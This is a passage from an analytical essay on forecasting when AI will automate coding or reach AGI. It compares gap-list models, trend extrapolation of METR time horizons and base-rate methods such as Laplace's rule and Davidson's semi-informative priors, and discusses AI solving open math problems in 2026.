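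| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon: tasks that take people about a month | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity: very large codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops: vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects that depend on each other | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
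| Specialization in an AI company's own work | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Other task difficulty gaps (unknown unknowns) | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |
| Unknown unknowns as a share of the sum | 13% | 9% | 20% |

An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The forecasters simulated the time-horizon gap separately and gave the other gaps lognormal distributions, which have a long upper tail. The median of a lognormal is the square root of the product of the two ends of its range, so Lifland's range of 1 to 30 months gives √30, or about 5.5 months. FutureSearch's figures combine two people's estimates and don't follow this rule exactly. Under the rule, its range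 for unknown unknowns would give a median of 10.8 months instead of 14.7.

Each run of the simulation draws a size for every gap and adds the sizes up. The draws have a correlation of 0.7, so if one gap is large, the others probably will be too.

The sums of medians in the table are only a rough guide, because the median of a sum can be much larger than the sum of the medians. Suppose two gaps are each equally likely to take 1, 5 or 30 months. Their medians add up to 10. But if the gaps are independent, the nine equally likely totals are 2, 6, 6, 10, 31, 31, 35, 35 and 60, with a median of 31. If the two gaps always take the same time, the total is 2, 10 or 60, with a median of 10, but the chance of a 60-month total rises from one in nine to one in three. A correlation of 0.7 falls between these cases, so the simulated medians are higher than the sums in the table.

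The last step converts months at the 2024 pace into calendar time, because the forecasters expected AI to speed up research. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would speed up algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing power, by a factor of 8.5. The model is based on the assumption that algorithms accounted for half of AI progress in 2024. If the other half continued at its 2024 pace, overall progress would be (1 + 8.5) / 2, or 4.75, times as fast by the time the last gap closed.

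If algorithmic progress starts at 1.1 times the 2024 pace and speeds up as the forecasters intended, the 42.5 months of gaps take about 28 calendar months. Without the 5.5 months for unknown unknowns, they take about 24. Lifland's allowance therefore delays the date by only about three and a half months, assuming AI helps with undiscovered obstacles as much as with the listed gaps.

### The reasons behind the last row

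Lifland and Jurkovic explain most of their other estimates, at least roughly. For feedback loops, Lifland guessed ranges for how much harder RE-Bench would be without its scores, how much of the full problem that covered, and how much of it AI would already have solved by then. He asked an AI model to combine the three ranges and accepted its answer. But neither he nor Jurkovic explains the allowance for unknown unknowns. The text under FutureSearch's figure for unknown unknowns is copied from its reasoning about feedback loops. The forecasters left this mistake in place when they corrected several others on the page in December 2025.

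Forecasters may be unable to justify in detail their estimates of something unknown, but their ranges are also odd. The top of Lifland's range is 30 times the bottom for unknown unknowns and 56 times the bottom for feedback loops, so he was more certain about the size of the obstacles he couldn't name than about one he could. Jurkovic gave the same range for unknown unknowns, engineering complexity and feedback loops.

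Dan Schwarz, who worked on FutureSearch's forecast, explains some of its reasoning in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*. He compares FutureSearch's 14.7 months with an average of 4.3 for the other two forecasters, and names communication between AI agents as the leading candidate for an unforeseen difficulty. Even on a single project, agents have to decide which approach to try, who does what and how to combine the results. This difficulty is plausible, but since Schwarz can name it, it is a known gap and could have had its own row. It also overlaps with the row for parallel projects.

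FutureSearch's larger estimates for the named gaps have clearer reasons. It disagreed most with the others about feedback loops, where it expected 18.3 months. Schwarz argues that if a task takes a person six months, developing an AI system to do it probably takes at least that long, because people need about six months to produce an example or check a result.

Lifland's allowance adds about 15% to his six other gaps. NASA programs that started at technology readiness level 4 took on average 78% longer than planned. The figures aren't directly comparable because Lifland's ranges for the other gaps already include some bad outcomes and NASA's delays had many causes, but 15% still looks small for a technology that doesn't exist yet. At the top of Lifland's range, the allowance would add about 81%.

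### Adjustments outside the model

The forecasters also published "all-things-considered" dates, which allow for factors the model leaves out. Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder moved from December 2028 to 2030, and Jurkovic's from 2027 to 2028. FutureSearch's moved from January 2032 to November 2033, mainly because governments might intervene, a war might break out, or AI companies might suffer setbacks or have other priorities.

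Most of these are not undiscovered technical problems. A war over Taiwan, for example, would delay a superhuman coder even if one were easy to build. The whole difference between the two sets of dates therefore overstates how much the forecasters allowed for technical surprises.

But Lifland later explained that unknown unknowns were also one of his reasons for choosing 2030, mainly because the model itself might have mistakes or limitations he hadn't noticed. His forecast therefore includes two allowances for surprises, one for the technology and one for the model. Both may be justified, but a reader who adds a third risks double counting.

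### Criticisms of the gaps model

In mid-2025, a physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of the forecast, and Lifland and his coauthors paid titotal $500 for pointing out errors in the model. The most important error was in how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. In an example from the forecasters' correction, the multiplier on algorithmic progress halfway there should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. Fixing this bug alone moved the median date about nine months later, more than Lifland's whole allowance for unknown unknowns.

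Lifland also found a mistake in his estimate for the cost and speed gap. He had estimated 6.9 months, but correcting his reasoning would have given about 9 months or almost two years, depending on the data. The larger figure would add more than a year to a gap that was already on the list.

titotal's broader objection was that people shouldn't base decisions on a model without a strong theoretical justification or a good fit to past data. Many different curves fit the record of AI time horizons about equally well, titotal pointed out, and they lead to very different dates. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters agree about the curves and accept that they combined parts of the gaps model badly. But they argue that the alternative to a model is intuition alone, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better. Someone deciding whether to go to law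 school, for example, is implicitly making a guess about AI timelines even if they refuse to put numbers on it.

That seems a reasonable defense of modeling in general, but it does little to justify the row for unknown unknowns, where the number comes from intuition. Writing the number down lets readers replace it with their own.

Another objection is that forecasters keep finding new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. One forecaster replied that people could usually tell that earlier benchmarks were far from enough, but accepted chess as a warning, since some people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play it well. Lifland and Jurkovic quote Lifland's related concern that AI progress on neat, easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him but had affected real work less than he expected.

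Each allowance implies a rate at which work on known gaps reveals new ones. Suppose each month of progress on known gaps reveals a fraction *m* of a month of new work, and progress on that work reveals more at the same rate. Then *L* months of listed gaps become *L* / (1 − *m*) months in total, the same arithmetic as for rework. Lifland's allowance turns 37 months into 42.5, which implies an *m* of about 0.13, and FutureSearch's implies 0.20. If each month revealed half a month of new work, the total would be double the time for the listed gaps.

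Lifland and FutureSearch used the same range of dates for saturating RE-Bench, but their medians for a superhuman coder were about three years apart. Most of that difference presumably comes from their estimates of the gaps between saturating the benchmark and reaching a superhuman coder. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly says that a crucial difference between the timelines of Lifland and the company Mechanize is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards the real goal. Better predictions of benchmark scores would not settle that disagreement.

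### A required time horizon instead of a list

Lifland and his colleagues have replaced the list of gaps with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), which predicts when AI will reach the time horizon needed to automate all of a company's coding. The model extrapolates measurements by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, and adjusts for changes in computing power, the number of researchers and help from AI.

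In a model like this, the required horizon includes the allowance for missing gaps. The simpler of the two methods in the April 2025 forecast already worked this way. Lifland thought AI would need to handle real work tasks that take people six months. But METR's test tasks are tidier than real work, and the people who attempted them were not top experts, so he raised the requirement on METR's scale to ten years. His 80% range was one month to 1,200 years.

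Raising the horizon from six months to ten years multiplies it by 20, which takes about 4.3 doublings. At the forecast's median of 4.5 months per doubling, this adds about 19 months. But the forecasters saw a substantial chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If that speedup started from the 15-minute horizon of early 2025, the same factor of 20 would add less than five months. The allowance therefore depends as much on how doubling times change as on the forecaster's opinion about what is missing.

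The newer model is also sensitive to this choice. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the model has 33 parameters, and that changing the one that controls whether doublings get easier could move its forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters.

Building the new model exposed an omission in the April 2025 model, which treated human and AI labor as the only input to better software and left out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Including computing power made the forecast date for a superhuman coder about a year later than under the simpler April method. Everyone in the field knew that experiments need computers, so the omission was more like the error handling that software planners forget than a scientific surprise.

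Lifland still adds time to the model's forecast. In December 2025, the model's median for automated coding was late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and limitations and a possible shortage of training data. He wrote that he was glad to have made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 model's forecast, from December 2028 to 2030, because the later date now looked more accurate. But he was comparing the old forecast with his new views, not with the date a superhuman coder actually arrived. He allowed less time for unknown mistakes than before because he considered the new model better tested.

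Faced with the same uncertainty, Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of AI 2027, instead kept the model's median and widened the range in both directions. He gave a 9% chance of a dramatic acceleration by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no human-level AI even by 2050. He wanted to err toward later dates out of caution, but his intuition and some private information suggested earlier ones.

### Forecasting from how much AI already helps

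In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two ways of estimating when companies will automate coding. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. In the simple version of the uplift method, (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AI can replace the engineers. On those estimates, (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so coding would be automated around May 2028.

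This method needs no list of gaps because the measured uplift already reflects obstacles that hold AI back in today's work, whether or not anyone has identified them. If AI agents communicate badly or misread vague instructions, for example, they help engineers less, and the uplift is lower. The method doesn't account for obstacles that matter only when people stop supervising AI, or for a weakness that improves more slowly than everything else. Brendan Halstead, a coauthor of the update, suggests that AI's reliability and judgment could become a bottleneck of this sort.

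Uplift is also hard to measure. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought were too low, while staff at the AI company Anthropic gave an average of 4 in an internal survey. With Kokotajlo's other estimates, automated coding would be about 33 months away if uplift is now 1.2 and about 13 months away if it is 4.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for each, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Similar dates also don't rule out an obstacle that all three methods omit.

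Halstead lowered the model's probabilities partly to allow for undiscovered obstacles. He cut the chance of automated coding by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. In the next stage, AI overtakes top human experts at almost everything. He made this stage take at least six months in a quarter of his simulations, even where the rest of the model implied less time, to allow for unknown bottlenecks that research must pass through in sequence. This minimum affects only the fastest scenarios, where a single overlooked step would matter most, so it is a more specific allowance than adding a few months to the median.

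### Counting missing breakthroughs

Another way to forecast AI is to count the breakthroughs it still needs and divide by how often breakthroughs happen. If two are missing and one comes every four years, the expected wait is eight years. Like the list of gaps, this works only if the count includes breakthroughs nobody has thought of.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo named two limitations that seemed especially plausible to him. AI systems might need to keep learning while they work, as people do, and to learn from much less data. But he wasn't sure that either was necessary for automating AI research, and he noted that AI had overcome one supposed limitation after another in the previous ten years. So even a forecaster with two candidates could reasonably put the number of obstacles at zero, one or two, or higher if he suspected that his list was incomplete.

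The rate also depends on what counts as a breakthrough. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, describes how researchers moved from systems that learned from labeled examples to generative AI, and later to models that use more computing power to work out each answer, after deep learning (training large neural networks) took over in about 2012. That is two major changes in 13 years, or one every 6.5 years. But Erdil also lists five abilities that had become prominent by 2025 and were missing from a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do: question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics. That is five in nine years, or one every 1.8 years.

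Erdil does not use these lists to calculate a date. If we did, two missing breakthroughs would take 13 years at the slower rate and less than four at the faster one. To be consistent, a forecaster would have to count future breakthroughs by the same standard as past ones. This is difficult because we know which past discoveries mattered but can only guess at future ones.

Even if the rate of breakthroughs were known exactly, a lot of uncertainty would remain. The table assumes one breakthrough every four years on average, equally likely to come at any moment.

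| Breakthroughs needed | Average wait | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 years | 2 to 16 years |
| 3 | 12 years | 4 to 21 years |
| 5 | 20 years | 10 to 32 years |

If breakthroughs come about once every four years, a forecaster who names two when five are needed will expect a wait of 8 years instead of 20, however carefully they have measured the rate. Using an average count can also mislead. For example, if AI is equally likely to need no more breakthroughs or four more, the average is two and the expected wait is 8 years, but the actual wait would be either nothing or about 16 years. Breakthroughs may also come faster as companies hire more researchers and use AI to help them, so the past rate might not last.

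Erdil argues that for tasks AI can't do at all, forecasters should consider how hard the tasks are instead of extrapolating from present abilities. The human brain shows that a learning method capable of human-level work exists. By 2025, AI companies had enough computing power to run and train a system on the brain's scale, and enough data for most tasks, so the missing part was the method. Erdil estimates that evolution used at most 10⁴⁵ basic computing operations to find it, whereas AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total.

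If the necessary amount is equally likely to be at any power of ten between those limits, a thousandfold increase by 2030 covers 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten. That gives a chance of 16 to 20%, which Erdil rounds to 20% and then halves to 10% to allow for errors in the model. He thinks the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 is significantly higher, because developers could make up for a worse method with more computing power.

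This approach requires no list of obstacles or breakthroughs, since it treats everything missing as one long search. But its estimate depends heavily on the assumed upper limit of that search. If the limit were 10³⁶ operations instead of 10⁴⁵, and developers had already used 10³⁰, the same thousandfold increase would give a 50% chance before any allowance for errors.

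## Base rates for reaching research goals

A forecaster can use the number of years people have tried and failed to reach a research goal to estimate when they will succeed, even without a list of obstacles. If they have failed every year for 70 years, success next year is unlikely. The record of failures reflects undiscovered obstacles as well as known ones.

### The rule of succession

In the 18th century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to turn such a record into a probability. Suppose each year of research is a trial with the same chance of success, *p*. Nobody knows *p*, so Laplace treated all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start.

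The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A long run of failures is much more likely if *p* is small, so after seeing one we should give small values more weight. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of *p* under these new weights:

∫*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = [1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2))] / [1/(*n* + 1)] = 1/(*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession can estimate the chance of reaching a goal that nobody has reached yet. After 70 years without success, it gives a 1/72, or 1.4%, chance of success in the next year. The chance of failing for ten more years is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81, so the chance of success within ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

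The rule works badly at the start of a project. With no failures yet, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Those estimates would have been too confident when work on fusion power began.

### Semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) adapted the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and as cheaply. A prior is a probability that someone assigns before considering particular evidence. Davidson's prior is "semi-informative" because Davidson used general knowledge about research goals but deliberately left out how close current AI systems seem to be to AGI.

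The main change is to let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability *f*, the chance of success in the first year. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

1 / (*n* + 1/*f*)

With *f* = 1/2, this is Laplace's rule, which is equivalent to starting the record with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A smaller *f* adds more imaginary failures, so *f* = 1/300 starts the record with one success and 299 failures.

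The same cancellation as before gives the chance of success within *m* more trials:

*m* / (*b* + *m*), where *b* = *n* + 1/*f* − 1

If AI research began in 1956, at the Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name, researchers have been trying to build AGI without success for about 70 years. With *f* = 1/2, *b* is 71 and the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or 12%. With *f* = 1/300, *b* is 369 and the chance is 10/379, or 2.6%.

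The chance reaches 50% when *m* equals *b*, which takes 71 years in the first case and 369 in the second. The mean wait is infinite in both cases, because the model allows values of *p* so small that success might take almost forever, so the median is more useful than the mean, as it is for the cost of IT projects.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson chose *f* by looking at several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, developments that transformed work and society, and notable mathematical conjectures (statements that mathematicians believe but haven't proved). Davidson settled on about 1/300 for a year of research and treated values from 1/1000 to 1/100 as reasonable.

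These values are easier to judge over a longer period. If a forecaster thinks a quarter of ambitious technologies arrive within 50 years of the first serious effort, then 50/(1/*f* − 1 + 50) must equal 0.25, which makes *f* about 1/150. An *f* of 1/300 implies a 14% chance in the first 50 years.

None of these classes fits AGI very well, and choosing one involves at least as much judgment as it does for a construction project. The start date is also debatable, since serious work on AGI could be said to have begun with deep learning in about 2012 or with the mechanical computers of the 19th century. The table shows the chance of success in the next ten years under different assumptions.

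| Failed years so far | *f* = 1/2 | *f* = 1/100 | *f* = 1/300 | *f* = 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 40% | 8.1% | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| 70 | 12% | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 200 | 4.7% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 0.8% |

The start date matters a great deal under Laplace's rule, but very little when *f* is small, because a few dozen real failures don't add much to hundreds of imaginary ones. This answers one common objection to the method, but not the objection about reference classes, since raising *f* from 1/1000 to 1/100 multiplies the estimate by about six after 70 years of failure.

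The record provides some evidence about *f*. Suppose a forecaster initially gives equal weight to Laplace's value of 1/2 and to 1/300. The chance of 70 failures in a row is 1.4% if *f* is 1/2 and 81% if it is 1/300. After seeing those failures, the forecaster should give 1/2 only 1.7% of the weight, and the combined chance of success in the next ten years is 2.8%. The record is much less useful for choosing between 1/300 and 1/1000, because 70 failures are quite likely under both.

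Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes the model as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, which are repeated attempts that each succeed or fail. Some readers objected online that research has no clear first trial, so nobody can sensibly assign a probability, *f*, to that trial succeeding. The best reply is probably that *f* sets how likely success seemed over the first few decades. Forecasters can have an opinion about that even if *f* doesn't describe a real event.

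### Counting researchers or computing power

A year of work by ten thousand researchers should count for more than a year of work by ten, so Davidson also counted trials in researcher-years and in computing power.

Suppose the number of researchers doubles every ten years. The next ten years will then contain about as much research as the previous seventy, instead of a seventh as much. If we choose *f* so that the chance of success over the first seventy years is the same as before (19%, from *f* = 1/300), the chance in the next ten is about 16% instead of 2.6%.

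Computing power grows much faster, and counting each unit of it as a trial gives silly results. If it triples every year, research over the next ten years will use tens of thousands of times as much as all of history so far, and success looks almost certain. A forecaster can avoid this by counting each doubling as a trial. When growth is steady, each year contains the same number of doublings, so this gives almost the same answer as counting years. It gives a higher chance of success only if growth has sped up. The forecaster has to decide whether success depends on the absolute or the percentage increase in effort, and past failures alone can't settle that.

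In 2021, Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other plausible choices gave 1% to 18%. An estimate that counted only years, with *f* = 1/300, would have been about 4%. The central estimate was higher because it also gave weight to the number of researchers and the amount of computing power, which were both growing.

Davidson also considered a version in which AGI requires several separate developments. Suppose it needs two, each with an *f* of 1/100, and researchers have worked on both for 70 years. If they have achieved neither, the chance of achieving both in the next ten years is about 0.3%. If they have already achieved one, the chance of achieving the other in that time is 5.6%. So even this method's estimate can depend on how many obstacles remain.

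### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematics has unusually good records of research goals, because mathematicians write down their open problems and usually agree on when someone has solved one. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected data on notable conjectures and found that the time to solve them roughly followed an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. An open conjecture therefore had about a 0.6% chance of being solved each year.

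On this curve, an old conjecture is as likely to be solved next year as a new one, whereas under Davidson's rule each year without a solution lowers the chance. For a conjecture that has been open for 167 years, the curve gives a 5.8% chance of a solution in the next ten years, while Davidson's rule with *f* = 1/169 gives 2.9%. The estimates differ because the curve assumes a known rate that is the same for all conjectures, while under Davidson's rule the rate is unknown and a long wait is a sign that this particular conjecture is hard.

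AI Impacts used mathematical conjectures that people still remember, and notes that this could distort the result in either direction. People may be more likely to remember solved conjectures, which would make solutions look more common than they were. But especially hard problems may also be more famous, which would have the opposite effect. The last hundred years also contain few data points. AI Impacts suggests using the times these conjectures took to solve as a prior for open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that those problems resemble mathematical ones.

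### AI changed the rate

All of those conjectures were waiting for people to solve them. In 2026, AI started solving well-known open problems at a much higher rate.

In April, the mathematician Terence Tao thought AI was good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones, but he warned in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that its "scattered successes" came among many unreported failures. Nobody knew how many problems AI had tried, so nobody could calculate its success rate. By July, AI had solved another problem that was about a century old, according to Roytburg's *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced that it had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A singularity is a point where the solution breaks down because the fluid begins to flow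 infinitely fast, according to Quanta Magazine.

On October 6, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, along with the number it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, with special cases solved in another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems tried. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by October 10, which hardly changes the rate. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

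At the rate AI Impacts found, people would solve about 24 of 4,000 notable conjectures in a year, so solving 234 would take them roughly ten years. Many of the 4,000 were probably less famous and easier than the conjectures in AI Impacts' sample. But Leech and colleagues also report that the results cover 90 problems from a list of the 500 most important in mathematics. At the old rate, people would solve three of those a year. AI systems compiled that list, so its ranking is questionable, but easy problems can't explain the whole difference.

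### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It states that all the important zeros of the zeta function (the inputs that make it equal zero) lie on a single line. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with the company's Claude models. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

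Few forecasters expected the Riemann Hypothesis to be solved so soon. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the forecasting website Metaculus projected a solution in the 2040s as late as July, and in about 2035 just before the announcement. Users probably expected it somewhat earlier than these forecasts suggest, since many don't keep them up to date.

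The base rate was even further off. After 167 years of failure, Laplace's rule gives a 1/169 chance of success in the next year, or about 0.06% over 40 days. The annual figure happens to match the rate from AI Impacts. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05%, adding that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz points out that Claude's biggest mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because a proof had already been found.

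One unlikely event doesn't refute a probability, and people who look for failed forecasts will find some. But this problem was chosen in advance. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who says that people had named the Riemann hypothesis for three decades as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

The number of years was also a poor measure of how hard people had tried. Howlett (2026) reported in May, in *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery*, that hardly anyone was working on the problem. So in many of the 167 years counted as failures, few people made a serious attempt.

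### Restarting the count for a new solver

Laplace's rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of success. If a new solver takes over, the old failures are still evidence that the problem is hard for people, but they may be weak evidence of how hard it is for the new solver.

In mid-October, a forecaster could have started a new count for AI. Anthropic had already reported one failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, in August. If we take OpenAI's 5.9% as the first-trial probability, the chance of success on the next attempt would be 1/(1 + 17), or about 5.5%, and the chance within ten attempts would be 37%. These figures are very crude, because the hypothesis was surely harder than a typical problem on OpenAI's list and the two companies used different models. Alpöge also guided Claude to the right setting before it took the lead, so the new solver was a person and an AI system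 together. But the calculation shows that the estimate depends heavily on whose failures we count.

A forecaster who isn't sure whether AI has raised the rate can average the two possibilities, weighting each by its probability. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the old rate of 0.6% a year still holds and a 10% chance that AI has raised it to 30%. The combined chance is about 3.5% a year, and 3 of those percentage points come from the second possibility. Even a forecaster who doubts that AI has changed much should therefore spend more time estimating the 10% and the 30% than refining the 0.6%.

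This also affects forecasts of AGI, because AI systems now do part of AI research. Davidson's formula counts 70 years of failure, but people did almost all of the research in those years without such help.

Forecasters can also overreact to a new solver. According to a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the prediction-market probability that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from about 5% to more than 50% within a week of the Riemann proof. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, though he thought the earlier estimate had been too low. A simple use of Laplace's rule has the same fault. With *s* successes in *n* trials, the rule gives (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so one success in one trial implies a 2/3 chance for the next famous problem, however different it is.

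### Failures that bring progress

Another objection is that the rule counts every failure equally, even if researchers got much closer to the goal. In Davidson's model, each year without AGI slightly lowers the chance of AGI in the next, even though AI systems in 2026 can do far more than those of 2021.

Davidson's approach deliberately leaves this evidence out so that forecasters can start with the prior and then adjust it for what they know about current systems. That is a fair reply, but the adjustment can be difficult. Claude's attempt in August failed to prove the hypothesis, but it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* still reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. That view was reasonable, since mathematicians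 can keep raising the share without ever reaching 100%.

The October release contained a stronger sign, a proof by OpenAI's model that no zeros lie beyond a certain distance from the critical line. A mathematician quoted by Leech and colleagues said it was the first result of its kind and that nobody had expected it without a proof of the full hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through the proof. A proof of the full hypothesis followed about six weeks later.

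Suppose a forecaster had judged this result five times as likely when a full proof is less than a year away as when it isn't. The chance of a proof within a year would then rise from the old rate of 0.6% to 2.9%, or from the combined rate of 3.5% to about 15%.

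## Whether to add time, multiply it or leave the trend alone

A forecaster who can measure progress towards a goal can extend the trend instead of listing obstacles or counting years of failure. Such a forecast may not need an allowance for undiscovered obstacles, since people were already running into unforeseen obstacles while the trend was forming.

Three forecasters argued about this in *AI Timelines* in November 2023. They estimated how long it would take AI to be able to do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years. Ajeya Cotra, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave 13, and Ege Erdil, of Epoch AI, gave 40.

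When Kokotajlo, Erdil and Cotra discussed their forecasts, Cotra told Kokotajlo that his left little room for Hofstadter's law, and Erdil thought the same of hers. Kokotajlo guessed that the other two wanted to multiply the whole forecast, whereas he would add about three years. Erdil confirmed that he would lengthen any forecast by multiplying, and said that adding a fixed time seemed a bad method without a strong reason specific to the field. Cotra didn't say which she preferred.

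For a three-year plan, adding three years and doubling both give six years. For a fifteen-year plan, adding three years gives 18 years and doubling gives 30. For a one-year plan, adding three years is more cautious, since it gives four years instead of two.

Kokotajlo added time because he thought Hofstadter's law was basically the planning fallacy, which affects forecasts made by imagining a series of steps but not, in his view, forecasts made by extending a trend. He argued that nobody looks at a graph of falling solar power prices and halves the slope because things take longer than expected. He saw his early scenarios as plans and his late ones as closer to trends, so he corrected only the early ones. He could easily imagine AI reaching the goal in 2025, about two years away, and he doubled that wait to get 2027. So he also multiplied, but only the part of his forecast that came from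 imagining steps.

Erdil's long forecast had a different basis. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think a model based mainly on computing power had captured most of what mattered. If it hadn't, he saw no other clear path to the goal and expected a much longer wait. He put the chance of waiting more than 75 years at one in three, and more than 175 years at one in five. Adding a fixed few years to a forecast could not represent that much doubt. But Erdil doubted whether the trend led to the goal at all, which is a separate question from whether the trend would slow down.

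### Counting past obstacles twice

Suppose an AI system's score on some measure doubles every six months, and reaching the goal takes six more doublings. In each six-month period, the developers spend four months on work they planned and two on problems they hadn't expected.

A planner who considers only the planned work expects 24 months. The record supports adding 50% for surprises, which gives 36. A forecaster who extends the trend gets 36 months without any adjustment, because the six-month doubling time already includes the surprises. Adding 50% to that forecast would give 54 months and count the same kind of delay twice.

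Kokotajlo's argument therefore seems right if future obstacles slow progress about as much as past ones did. That assumption could fail if the trend depends on something that is running out. In the 2023 discussion, Cotra expected companies to increase their spending on computing power easily for three or four years. After that, they would need more data centers and chip factories, and progress would be slower. A trend measured during the easy years would not reflect the obstacles to building a chip factory. If a trend depends on companies finishing construction projects on time, the planning fallacy applies to those projects.

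The trend also has to measure progress toward the goal. Cotra thought the roboticist Hans Moravec's old forecast was looking very good. Erdil disagreed because, as he understood it, Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain by about 2010. If that happened in 2037, near Cotra's median, it would take 49 years instead of 22, an overrun ratio of 2.2. Moravec had extended the trend in computing power, and computers did get faster at roughly the expected rate. The delay came in turning fast computers into capable programs, which the trend didn't measure.

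### The trend in time horizons

The best-known trend in AI forecasting, METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate, has the same difficulty. The test tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that these tasks are much cleaner than most real work and that AI does worse on messier ones.

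In January, METR (2026) estimated that this time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 mainly because METR had just expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

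If the horizon is now *H* and the goal requires a horizon of *G*, a steady trend with doubling time *D* takes

time remaining = *D* × log₂(*G*/*H*)

This formula helps show when to add time and when to multiply it. Suppose real work turns out to need a horizon *k* times longer than the forecaster assumed. This hidden gap between the measure and the goal adds *D* × log₂ *k* to the time remaining, which is the same number of months however far away the goal is. A hidden slowdown multiplies the time remaining, so if each doubling turns out to take twice as long, that time doubles.

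The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours and assumes the goal is a task that takes a person a year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon must therefore grow by a factor of 50, or 5.6 doublings. The last column shows the extra time if AI needs a horizon 20 times longer to do the same job outside the tests.

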